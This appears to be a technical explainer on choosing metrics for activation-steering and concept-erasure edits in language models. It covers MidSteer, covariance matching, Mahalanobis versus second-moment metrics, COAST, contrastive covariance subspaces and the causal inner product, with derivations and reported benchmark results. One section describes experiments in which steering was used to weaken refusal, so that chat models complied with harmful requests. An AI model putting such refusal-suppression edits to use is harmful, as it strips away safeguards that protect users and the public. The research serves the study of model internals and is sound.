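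The results for text are more mixed. The researchers tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat by editing the output of every attention layer. They prompted the model with toxic openings and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. At strength 5, MidSteer lowered the score from 0.371 to 0.281, compared with 0.346 for the reversal and 0.380 for the standard recipe. A language model also rated, from 0 to 10, how well the edited model handled four unrelated subjects, such as mathematics and sarcasm. This rating fell from 8.46 to 3.11 with the standard recipe and was 8.48 with MidSteer.

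The edit that gives the source concept the target's cross-covariance has strength 1, and at that strength toxicity was 0.388, slightly higher than with no edit. Strength 5 multiplies the displacement by five. The result is still the smallest edit for some constraint, but that constraint moves the cross-covariance five times as far as the definition of a switch requires. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, MidSteer still preserved unrelated subjects well but lost its advantage on toxicity. The toxicity score was 0.265 without an edit and 0.256 with MidSteer at strength 5, compared with 0.244 for the reversal and 0.239 for the standard recipe, which also cut helpfulness by more than half.

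### Matching covariances as well as means

Two groups can have the same mean and still differ in spread, which a nonlinear classifier can use. Singh and colleagues therefore add a second constraint, that the edited group must also have the other group's covariance. If Σ₀ is the covariance of the group to be edited and Σ₁ is the target, then P must satisfy

PΣ₀Pᵀ = Σ₁

Here P appears twice, so the constraint ties its rows together and we can't solve for them separately. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so the constraint gives only n(n + 1)/2 equations for the n² entries of P. For the 768-dimensional representations of GPT-2 Small, this leaves 294,528 degrees of freedom. They correspond to rotations, since we can whiten the group, rotate it in any way, and then give it the target covariance.

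The constraints in Singh and colleagues' problem don't fully determine the edit, contrary to a remark in their appendix, because P doesn't have to be symmetric and positive definite. The measure of distance therefore matters. Statisticians have long known about this freedom from whitening, where the target covariance is the identity. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) describes five common whitening methods and shows that each is optimal by a different criterion. The symmetric matrix Σ^(−1/2) keeps the whitened data as close as possible to the original data in Euclidean distance. Another method keeps them as close as possible to the *standardised* data, in which each coordinate has variance one. A line of algebra shows that this method also gives the smallest whitening edit under a metric that weights each coordinate by one over its standard deviation,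 so changing the metric changes the edit.

For steering, the relevant theory is optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) states the standard result for two Gaussian distributions and Euclidean distance. The best map is affine, and its cost is the squared distance between the means plus a term that depends only on the two covariances. Singh and colleagues use the same map:

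P = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2)

They note that the transport cost can use any metric, but derive only the Euclidean edit. The general case follows from a change of coordinates. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Symmetric Positive Definite Matrices via Generalized Bures-Wasserstein Geometry*, show that the least cost under another metric equals the least Euclidean cost after rescaling both distributions. (Their matrix M is the inverse of the one used here.) The edit multiplies the data by M^(1/2), applies the Euclidean map between the rescaled covariances, and multiplies the result by M^(−1/2).

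A small example shows that the result really changes. Let both groups have mean zero, let Σ₀ be the identity, and let the target have variance 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. (The large number only keeps the arithmetic clean.) Under the Euclidean metric, the best edit stretches the first coordinate:

(x₁, x₂) → (10x₁, x₂)

Under the metric M = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], the best edit is

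(x₁, x₂) → (8x₁ − 6x₂, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

Both edits produce exactly the required covariance. The stretch has the smaller mean squared Euclidean displacement, 81 against 85.4, but under M the other edit is smaller, 75 against 81. In general, the Euclidean map stays optimal under M only if M and P commute (MP = PM). This always holds when one covariance is a multiple of the other, because P is then a uniform rescaling. In the special case where the covariances are equal, the whole edit is a translation.

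When Singh and colleagues repeated the biography test with vectors from Llama-2-7B, matching covariances as well as means narrowed the gap between men and women more than matching means alone, but accuracy was slightly lower. The root mean square gap was 0.143 before the edit, 0.139 after matching means and 0.085 after matching both. Accuracy was 78.6%, 79.7% and 78.3%, respectively. The two edits did about equally well on a different bias, involving African-American English in tweets.

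They also edited GPT-2 Large's representations as it generated text. Mean matching cut the share of toxic continuations from 25% to 16%, and matching both mean and covariance cut it to 9%. A larger model's perplexity on the text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with mean matching and to 30.7 with both constraints. When they applied the covariance edit to every representation instead of only the toxic ones, toxicity fell to 3%, but GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 22.6 to 54.0. All of these edits use the Euclidean map, so the results show the value of an additional constraint but not whether another metric would have done better.

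### A rule for when the metric matters

These cases follow from one short derivation. Let D = P − I, so that the edit displaces a centred representation x̃ = x − μ by Dx̃. Erasure requires DΣ_xz = −Σ_xz, reversal requires DΣ_xz = −2Σ_xz, and MidSteer requires Dσ₁ = σ₂ − σ₁. Each of these has the form

DC = B

for two known matrices C and B. Assume that Σ is invertible and that the columns of C are independent. Then one solution is

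D* = B(CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁻¹CᵀΣ⁻¹

and it contains no M. Any other solution is D* + E, where EC = 0. The additional term E changes the average cost by the average of (Ex̃)ᵀM(Ex̃), which can't be negative, plus a cross term that contains the product EΣD*ᵀ. But ΣD*ᵀ equals C multiplied by another matrix, and EC is zero, so the cross term vanishes. D* is therefore the smallest edit under every metric.

Probe readings work differently because they constrain the output from the other side. Suppose we want to change k independent readings of one representation. Put the k probes into the columns of a matrix Q and the desired changes into a list r, so that Qᵀd = r. The smallest displacement is

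d = M⁻¹Q(QᵀM⁻¹Q)⁻¹r

With k = 1, this is the formula at the start of the section. If there are as many independent probes as coordinates, Q is invertible and the expression simplifies to (Qᵀ)⁻¹r. M cancels because the readings alone determine the displacement. With fewer probes, the readings leave n − k dimensions of the displacement free, and M determines which of the possible displacements is smallest.

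The metric thus has no effect on the edit when the constraint fixes the whole mean or the whole cross-covariance, because each output direction then has its own condition. It matters when the constraint fixes only one or a few probe readings, or couples the output coordinates, as covariance matching does. Even then, it can have no effect in special cases, such as when a probe lies along an axis of M. As with LEACE, M must be the same for every representation.

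### When nobody knows which probe the model uses

So far we have taken the probe q as given. In practice, a researcher fits a probe to labelled data, and the model may rely on a different one. Labels can be noisy, or the model may track a concept that only correlates with the intended one, such as what people believe instead of what is true. EleutherAI looks at this problem in another blog post, prompted by Sam Marks and Max Tegmark's finding that adding vectors along the mean difference steers transformers effectively.

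The post assumes that the model's concept has a linear predictor, βᵀx + α, with unknown β, and that this predictor does better on the researcher's labels than any constant guess. The loss must be convex, and it must decrease with the predictor's score for examples with the concept and increase with it for the others. Cross-entropy meets both conditions.

This alone implies that βᵀδ > 0. Suppose βᵀδ ≤ 0. Then examples with the concept score no higher on average than examples without it. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each score with its group's average can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both group averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this never lowers the score of an example with the concept or raises the score of one without it. Now every example has the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor, which contradicts the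 assumption.

Conversely, any β with βᵀδ > 0 beats a constant guess after a suitable positive rescaling and choice of α. So the researcher knows only that β lies in this half-space.

Adding a vector u to the representation changes the model's reading by βᵀu. If u is a positive multiple of the mean difference δ, this change is positive for every possible β. For any other direction of u, some β in the half-space makes the change negative, so the edit pushes the model the wrong way. EleutherAI concludes that the mean difference has the best worst case among all directions of unit length.

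In the running example, δ = (1, 0). The edit (1, −1), which is smallest under M = Σ, lowers the reading by 1 if the model's predictor has weights β = (1, 2). The Mahalanobis edit (1, 0.5) lowers the reading by 0.5 if β = (1, −3). But the edit (1, 0) raises the reading by 1 in both cases.

The post measures unit length with the Euclidean norm, but its conclusion doesn't depend on that choice. The length of u doesn't affect whether βᵀu is positive, so a different metric would only change how far to move along δ. This gives the mean difference a second metric-free justification, in addition to mean matching.

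The guarantee is fairly weak, however. The weights β can be arbitrarily small and still beat a constant guess, so the theorem guarantees that the reading changes in the right direction but sets no minimum size for the change. It also covers every β in the half-space, including ones that no trained network would plausibly use. A researcher with good evidence about β can get a larger effect from an edit of the same length by moving along M⁻¹β, but must then choose M. The theorem also covers only the reading of the target concept. Adding δ can raise or lower the reading of any other feature whose probe isn't orthogonal to δ.

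## Should the activation covariance be inverted or used as it is?

Moving along M⁻¹β requires choosing a metric M. The activations are the most readily available source, but researchers have derived opposite metrics from them. The Mahalanobis metric inverts the covariance matrix, so a step of a given length counts as largest in directions where the data hardly vary. The second-moment metric uses the second-moment matrix without inverting it, so a step counts as largest in directions where activations are large. Advocates of both want to avoid side effects but disagree about what causes them.

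### Opposite costs for the same step

The difference is easiest to see along the principal axes of the data, the perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Let v be the variance along an axis and w the probe's weight on it. The table gives the penalty for a unit step along that axis and, up to a factor common to all axes, how far the smallest edit moves along it.

| Metric | Cost of a unit step | Movement along the axis |
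|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, M = I | 1 | w |
| Mahalanobis, M = Σ⁻¹ | 1/v | wv |
| Covariance as it is, M = Σ | v | w/v |

Suppose a probe weights two axes equally, and one has 100 times the variance of the other. The Mahalanobis edit moves 100 times as far along the higher-variance axis as along the other, while setting M = Σ reverses this ratio.

The edit direction depends on the inverse of the metric's matrix M. The Mahalanobis metric uses M = Σ⁻¹, so its edit points along Σq and needs no matrix inversion. With M = Σ, the edit points along Σ⁻¹q, and small errors in estimating the low-variance directions of Σ become large errors in the edit.

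The second moment differs from the covariance when the mean is not zero, since E[xxᵀ] = Σ + μμᵀ. The running example, Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], has mean zero, so the two are equal. If the mean were (0, 10), the second-moment matrix would be [[2, 1], [1, 101]], and the smallest edit under the second-moment metric that raises the first coordinate by 1 would change from (1, −1) to about (1, −0.01). Shifting the mean increases the penalty for changing the second coordinate, even though that coordinate varies no more than before. The Mahalanobis edit stays at (1, 0.5).

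### The case for staying typical

Mahalanobis distance from the mean measures how unusual a point is. For Gaussian data, the log density at x is a constant minus half the squared distance, (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Adding the same vector d to every representation raises the average squared distance from n, the number of coordinates, to n + dᵀΣ⁻¹d, because the cross term averages to zero. So among translations that change the probe's reading by a given amount, the Mahalanobis edit leaves the representations least unusual on average. In the example, adding (1, 0.5) raises the average from 2 to 2.5, and adding (1, −1) raises it to 7.

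The underlying assumption is that later layers work reliably only on representations like those they normally receive. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this assumption. It steers along the mean difference δ and uses Mahalanobis distance only to set the strength. For each input, it adds the largest multiple of δ that keeps the result within the region containing 95% of the examples that show the target behaviour. If no multiple reaches that region, it uses the one that comes closest. Both multiples have a closed form because the squared distance is quadratic in the strength.

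Used this way, the metric sets an upper limit on the edit, which can still be large. In the running example, if the groups are Gaussian and a representation starts at the centre of the group without the concept, the rule allows a strength of about 3.1. That moves the representation past the other group's centre to the far edge of that group.

Vogels and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets and six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On five of the models, its steering score, averaged over the datasets, was 0.01 to 0.18 higher than that of MERA, which sets the strength from a linear probe. On the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, MERA scored 0.05 higher. Adding the mean difference at a fixed strength did worse than the new method on all six. Neither alternative caps the strength with a Euclidean distance, so the scores are better evidence for adapting the limit to each input than for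 using the Mahalanobis metric.

In thousands of dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance is insensitive to small shifts. For Gaussian data with 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance from the mean averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 90, so a shift that adds 5 to it is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Vogels and colleagues therefore project the data onto a few principal axes before measuring distance. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025), which measures how far an activation lies from those of text that complies with a policy, also derives the distance for the top k axes alone. The truncated distance does not count movement along the discarded axes, which have the lowest variance and which the full Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily.

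The Mahalanobis metric can also fail because of correlations in the data. Suppose the first coordinate tracks how polite a text is and the second how formal it is. The two are correlated, so the Mahalanobis edit (1, 0.5) makes a text more formal as well as more polite. This keeps the representation typical, but the added formality is wrong for a user who wanted a polite, casual reply.

### Why the mean difference already takes the covariance into account

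For the probe q = Σ⁻¹δ, the inverse covariances in the probe and the metric cancel, so the smallest Mahalanobis step points along the mean difference δ. Someone who adds the mean difference is therefore already using the covariance. Statisticians call this probe linear discriminant analysis and usually write it with the within-group covariance, which gives the same direction.

Logistic regression finds the same direction when the two groups are Gaussian with a shared covariance. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows that if the groups have centres θ and −θ and covariance Σ, this direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹θ. Whitening makes both groups spherical, so by symmetry the best direction for separating them runs from one centre to the other. In whitened coordinates that direction is Σ^(−1/2)θ, and rewriting the probe for the original coordinates multiplies it by Σ^(−1/2) again.

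Mass-mean probing uses the difference between the class means as its direction, without fitting a probe. To classify new examples from the same distribution, it multiplies this difference by the inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹. The corrected vector is the right one for reading the concept, but under the Mahalanobis metric the concept should be edited along the uncorrected mean difference.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) connects the two vectors through a family of directions,

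w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ

where Σ_W is the covariance within the groups. At λ = 0 this is the discriminant probe. For Gaussian groups with a shared covariance, no other score ranks examples with the concept above examples without it more reliably. As λ grows, the direction approaches δ.

Each w_λ is the smallest step for the discriminant probe under the metric M = I + λΣ_W⁻¹, a sum of the Euclidean and Mahalanobis metrics, so raising λ gives more weight to staying typical. In the running example, the direction goes from (1, −1) at λ = 0 to (1, 0) in the limit of large λ. It is about (1, −0.42) when λ equals the average variance within the groups, a value that gives equal weight to the covariance and to that of a round cloud with the same total variance. The paper warns against treating this value as a general balance point between probing and steering, because estimating the covariance differently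 would change it.

### LEACE as a projection

For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE moves each representation along δ to the hyperplane δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = 0, where the discriminant probe's output equals its value at the mean. Because of the cancellation, δ is also the direction of the smallest Mahalanobis step that changes the probe's output by a given amount, so the point LEACE reaches is the nearest one on the hyperplane under that metric. In the example, the hyperplane is the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and LEACE sends (1, 0) to (0, 0).

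Other metrics give other points on the diagonal. The Euclidean projection, the shorter edit from the previous section, sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the projection with M = Σ sends it to (0.6, 0.6). Because both maps are linear and δ = (1, 0), these points are also the differences between the group means after the edit. A pointwise projection erases the concept only if M⁻¹q is a multiple of δ, as it is for the Mahalanobis metric.

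### The case for protecting other features

Nguyen and colleagues start from a different worry. In COAST (collateral-damage minimizing activation steering), they treat every other feature of a representation as a direction f and measure the feature by its dot product with the representation. An edit with displacement d changes this dot product by fᵀd. Their collateral damage is the average squared change over all features other than the target:

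E[(fᵀd)²] = dᵀE[ffᵀ]d

The metric is E[ffᵀ], not its inverse, because moving in a direction that many features share disturbs all of them. Treating all features as equally important doesn't by itself make this metric Euclidean, since the features may cluster.

To protect some features more than others, Nguyen and colleagues multiply each feature's term in the damage matrix by a weight. One can estimate the weighted matrix with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a representation into a sum of feature vectors with varying strengths. Each feature's weight is then its mean squared strength on ordinary text. This method requires a good autoencoder for every model and layer, and it ignores the tendency of some features to be active together. COAST therefore uses the second moment of the activations, which includes the weighted features and their co-activations, so neither has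 to be listed. The second moment is the exact damage matrix if we treat each activation vector from ordinary text as a feature to protect.

Including the co-activation terms doesn't always protect other features. In the politeness example, let politeness and formality be the coordinate axes. Without co-activation, the weighted matrix is diagonal, with entries 2 and 1, and the smallest edit that raises politeness by 1 is (1, 0), which leaves formality unchanged. With co-activation, the matrix is Σ and the smallest edit is (1, −1), which lowers formality by as much as it raises politeness. Its squared norm under Σ is 1, compared with 2 for the edit that changes only politeness, because the positive co-activation term reduces the norm when the two features change in opposite directions.

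Weighting by activation strength also assumes that features matter in proportion to how strongly and how often they occur, so it does little to preserve a rare feature that decides an important answer. Because it favors low-variance directions, it can produce edits that barely affect the output. In the small transformer described in the first section, the shortest edit for a least-squares probe used low-variance directions and hardly changed the output. With M = Σ, the edit would use those directions even more.

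One can argue for the Euclidean metric when the directions of the other features are unknown. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if those features could point in any direction perpendicular, or nearly perpendicular, to the target, the Euclidean edit minimises the largest change to any of them. COAST uses the activation statistics to justify departing from this cautious choice.

### How COAST finds its edit

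COAST also preserves the length of each representation h by rescaling h to length one, editing it, and then restoring the original length. Let s be the unit-length steering direction. The edited vector x must have length one, and its dot product with s, which is the cosine of the angle between them, must equal a prescribed value α. The vectors that meet both conditions form a circle of latitude on the unit sphere, with s at the pole.

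Under the Euclidean metric, the nearest point on that circle has a simple formula, Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), which rotates h straight towards s until the cosine reaches α. Other metrics have no such formula, although the problem reduces to finding the roots of an equation in one variable. COAST uses gradient descent instead. It starts at the Slerp point, computes the direction that lowers the damage fastest, removes the part that would leave the circle, and moves along the circle. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the continuous version of this descent reaches the global minimum.

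The experiments used only one step, of size 0.3, after scaling the matrix so that its largest eigenvalue was 1. Such a step can move the Slerp point by at most 0.6 times the length of Slerp's displacement. If that displacement lies in directions whose second moment is at most a hundredth of the largest, the limit falls to 0.6% of that length. The tested edits may therefore have been much closer to Slerp than to the true optimum.

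### What the second-moment metric gained in tests

Nguyen and colleagues used COAST to weaken refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. They built the steering direction from the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests, and counted an edit as successful when the model complied with a harmful test request. They measured accuracy on small versions of six standard benchmarks, with 100 questions each, and estimated the second moment from 100,000 tokens of web text.

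The four models had 3 to 14 billion parameters. At equal success rates, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of ActAdd, which adds a multiple of the steering vector. COAST's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of Angular Steering, which rotates representations within a fixed plane. The methods differ in more than the metric. Unlike ActAdd, COAST preserves each representation's length, and it adapts its target to each representation by multiplying α by the absolute value of the representation's existing cosine with s. Angular Steering used one direction for the whole model, while COAST used a separate one at each point of intervention.

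Slerp shares all of these features with COAST, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the metric. The table shows averages over steering strengths, in percent.

| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |
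| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |

COAST and Slerp differ in accuracy by a third of a point or less in either direction. COAST's success is 2 points higher than Slerp's on the smallest model and 0.7 points lower on the largest. Its only consistent gain is on school mathematics problems, where it led on all four models by 0.3 to 2.3 points. The averages come without error bars. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Slerp's occasional lead to the step size and expect finer tuning to remove it. Most of COAST's advantage over ActAdd and Angular Steering therefore seems to come from what it shares with Slerp.

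They also report a correlation below −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on each of the six benchmarks, and take it as evidence that the damage measure predicts lost ability. Each correlation pools results from ActAdd and COAST at many strengths on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Stronger edits move representations further and also lower accuracy, so squared Euclidean length might well correlate with accuracy about as strongly. One could test the metric by comparing edits of equal success and checking whether those with less damage keep more accuracy.

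### Subtracting the variance of other concepts

Both metrics use one matrix for all the data, so they can't separate variation that belongs to the concept from other variation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of several concepts to separate the two.

They first take the mean of the target concept's representations minus the average of all the concepts' means. They then compute a scatter matrix for each concept. This is the second moment of its representations around that common average, so it records both how a concept varies and how far it lies from the others. From the target's scatter they subtract r times the average scatter of the other concepts, where r is a weight they choose:

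A = S_target − r · (average S of the other concepts)

The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the target varies a lot and the other concepts vary little. Xenos and colleagues project the mean difference onto the span of the top k eigenvectors to get a single steering vector. A usually can't serve as a metric, because it has negative eigenvalues. The method changes the vector that is added to the representation, but it doesn't define a smallest edit.

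To test whether the projection removes unwanted content, they built two training sets of equal size for each of ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. One set kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. On the skewed set, the plain mean difference had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the overrepresented topic, so it was mostly a topic vector. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, down 46% from 0.565 on the natural set. The projected vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, which is 12% below its score on the natural set. Deleting the topic direction by hand, which requires topic labels, gave a score of 0.583.

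When the concept groups are of equal size, the plain vector in this test is a multiple of δ, the mean difference between the target and all other examples. It is therefore the smallest Mahalanobis step for a discriminant probe fitted to the same skewed data. The Mahalanobis metric can't correct the skew because δ already contains the topic difference.

In their main experiments, Xenos and colleagues compared their method with six other steering methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, testing AxBench concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. Their method scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and domain. Tuning gave it an advantage, since they chose k and r separately for each concept, while most of the other methods had only a strength to set. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, it still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12. On AxBench, a plain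 instruction in the prompt did better than any steering method. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, the instruction scored 1.03 and the projected vector scored 0.84.

Twenty-three people rated 296 of the AxBench responses and ranked the study's five methods in the same order as the automated judge. They preferred the projected vector for how clearly the concept came through, but rated it somewhat lower on fluency and relevance.

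The projection requires labelled examples of other concepts. On AxBench, 5 to 10 examples gave most of the benefit, and the score was lower with 50 than with 20. None of the six rival methods used a second-moment metric like COAST's, so the experiments don't show whether the projection would still help an edit that already avoids directions where activations are large.

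## What is the causal inner product, and is it the right one for edits?

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) build a metric from the model's unembedding vectors, on the principle that concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal. Their theory concerns the final-layer representation λ.

### Concepts as pairs of tokens

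Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about a word that can change while the rest stays the same. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so they form a counterfactual pair, as do "actor" and "actress". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't be French and Russian at once.

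A concept W has a direction γ_W in the unembedding space if γ(queen) − γ(king), and the same difference for every other pair, is a positive multiple of γ_W. This direction works as a probe. When we compare two tokens, the normalising constant of the softmax cancels, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = αλᵀγ_W

where the positive number α depends on the pair. If French text were mostly about men, a probe fitted to text could pick up that correlation. γ_W comes from word pairs alone, so it doesn't.

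The concept also has a direction λ_W in the representation space. It is the difference between the representations of two contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", that shift the odds of W and leave every causally separable concept alone. Park and colleagues prove that it satisfies

λ_Wᵀγ_W > 0 and λ_Wᵀγ_Z = 0

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. Adding a multiple of λ_W to a representation therefore raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves those of "roi" over "king" where they were.

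γ_W is a covector and λ_W is a displacement. We can estimate γ_W from word pairs, which are easy to collect, but estimating λ_W directly requires prompts that differ in exactly one concept, which are hard to write. An inner product would let us compute λ_W from γ_W instead.

### Why the model's behaviour doesn't fix the angles

Euclidean geometry would convert γ_W into a displacement by simply adding it to λ. The objection to this starts from a symmetry of the softmax. Take any invertible matrix A and any vector β, and replace

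γ → Aγ + β, λ → A⁻ᵀλ

Each token's score becomes λᵀA⁻¹(Aγ + β) = λᵀγ + λᵀA⁻¹β. The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels and no probability changes. The training objective depends on γ and λ only through these probabilities, so it has the same value for every version, even though the angles between the vectors change.

The table shows an example with a four-word vocabulary. It gives each word's unembedding vector and the change in the word's score when we add either of two displacements to λ.

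| Token | γ | Change after adding (1, 0) | Change after adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| queen | (0, −1) | 0 | +1 |
| roi | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |

The gender direction is (1, 0), since "queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi" both equal (2, 0). The language direction is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. The matrix A = [[1, −1], [0, 1]] leaves the gender direction unchanged and sends the language direction to (0, 1), so the two become perpendicular. The model makes the same predictions as before.

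In the original coordinates, adding the gender direction (1, 0) to λ changes gender but also pushes the model towards French, because it raises "roi" by 2 relative to "king" and "reine" by 2 relative to "queen". Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and doesn't affect the choice of language.

### Deriving the inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as any inner product γᵀKγ′ under which the vectors of causally separable concepts W and Z are orthogonal, so γ_WᵀKγ_Z = 0. Kγ_W then satisfies both conditions for λ_W. If the space has a basis made of γ_W and the vectors of concepts causally separable from W, then λ_W must be a positive multiple of Kγ_W.

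To find K, Park and colleagues assume that when concepts W and Z are separable, the readings λ_Wᵀγ and λ_Zᵀγ should be uncorrelated over tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For example, learning that a random token is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They draw from the vocabulary rather than from running text because separable concepts may well be correlated in text. Without this assumption, one could solve for a matrix that makes separable concepts orthogonal, but that would require thousands of well-estimated concepts, which nobody has.

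Now suppose the representation has n dimensions and there are n mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. Scale each direction to length one under K and put them into the columns of a matrix G. Then:

1. The columns are orthonormal under K, so GᵀKG = I and K = (GGᵀ)⁻¹.
2. The matching displacements are the columns of KG. Their readings are uncorrelated, so GᵀK Cov(γ) KG is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
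3. Step 1 also gives GᵀK = G⁻¹, so Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

If D is the identity, Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = K⁻¹, and the inner product and steering direction are

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W

For the four words, Cov(γ) is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], the matrix from the running example, and the formula maps the gender direction (1, 0) to (1, −1).

The n entries of D are free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. For steering along one of the n concepts, a wrong D changes the size of the edit but not its direction, because under the same assumptions Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_i equals Kγ_i multiplied by the i-th entry of D. A wrong D also changes the measured angles between concepts that aren't separable.

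The formula also gives an inner product that, unlike Euclidean angles, stays the same when every γ becomes Aγ + β. The covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, so A cancels out.

In the notation of the earlier sections, the metric on displacements of λ is M = Cov(γ), not its inverse, because the inverse measures unembedding vectors, which are covectors. The squared length dᵀCov(γ)d is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the change in score that d causes. It is 1 for (1, −1) and 2 for (1, 0), matching the columns of the table. A displacement that raises all scores equally has length zero. All tokens are weighted equally, including word fragments that could never come next, so this is the Fisher metric at a uniform prediction.

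### The tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the proposal on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from a standard collection of word analogies (verb forms, plurals, countries and capitals), four were translations between European languages, and one was the difference between common and uncommon synonyms. Each concept had 4 to 63 word pairs. They dropped words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "princess", which becomes "prin" and "cess".

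They estimated each γ_W as the average difference over its pairs. To check that each concept has a single direction, they left out one pair at a time and projected it onto the direction computed from the others. For all but one concept, the held-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

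Next, they plotted the causal inner product between all pairs of concepts, and most were close to zero. The larger values fell into blocks, one among the ten verb concepts and another among the language pairs. Capitalisation also had larger inner products with every language pair except French and Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns.

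The Euclidean product did surprisingly well on the same concepts, and most separable pairs were roughly orthogonal under it too. But the direction from common to uncommon words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and English-to-French barely overlapped with French-to-German or French-to-Spanish, although all of them involve French. The causal product corrected both problems. On the newer Gemma-2B, the Euclidean product no longer reflected meaning at all, while the causal product still did. Gemma uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, and Park and colleagues suspect that this gives the origin of the space a meaning that affects Euclidean angles.

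For the interventions, they had ChatGPT-4 generate prompts such as "Long live the", and kept 15 for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". They then added αCov(γ)⁻¹γ_W to λ, with α rising from 0 to 0.4. Steering towards female raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but not those of "King" over "king". Steering towards upper case raised only the second, and steering from French to Spanish changed neither. With steering towards female, "queen" was the most likely next token after "Long live the" from α = 0.2 onwards, and "woman" was the most likely after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" at α = 0.4.

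The results on odds are less independent of the heat map than they look. At the final layer the scores are linear in λ, so the log odds of "King" over "king" change by exactly

αγ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹(γ(King) − γ(king))

whatever the prompt. This is α times a causal inner product, so a pair of concepts that is orthogonal in the heat map has to pass the intervention test as well, up to noise in the individual word pairs. Park and colleagues also compared the two inner products only through heat maps. They report no intervention that adds γ_W itself, so the size of the behavioural gain over the Euclidean edit is unknown.

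### Orthogonality is easy to get

We may learn little about a model from finding that its concepts are nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 critique by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reports that the orthogonality in this line of work appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

Two effects could produce this near-orthogonality. First, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so unrelated vectors are already almost perpendicular. Second, using the causal inner product is the same as whitening the unembedding vectors and then measuring ordinary angles, and whitening also pushes concepts toward orthogonality. If a vocabulary had just one more token than the space has dimensions, whitening would put the tokens at the corners of a regular simplex, and any two concepts estimated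 from pairs with no tokens in common would be *exactly* orthogonal, whatever the words meant. LLaMA-2 has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions, so the effect is weaker there but in the same direction.

The heat map is therefore informative where orthogonality fails. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept this and look mainly at the exceptions. They used all 28 pairs of four Germanic and four Romance languages, plus three concepts unrelated to language. In Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the directions for most pairs that shared no language were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The exceptions followed known relationships. Directions involving German overlapped with capitalisation. The direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text, although neither language is in the pair.

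This is better evidence than near-zero angles, since neither high dimension nor whitening explains why the exceptions match linguistic similarity. It isn't evidence against the Euclidean product, though. Marinov and colleagues write that the covariance adjustment reduces the overlap between languages, but they plot only the adjusted product, and a Euclidean heat map might show the same exceptions.

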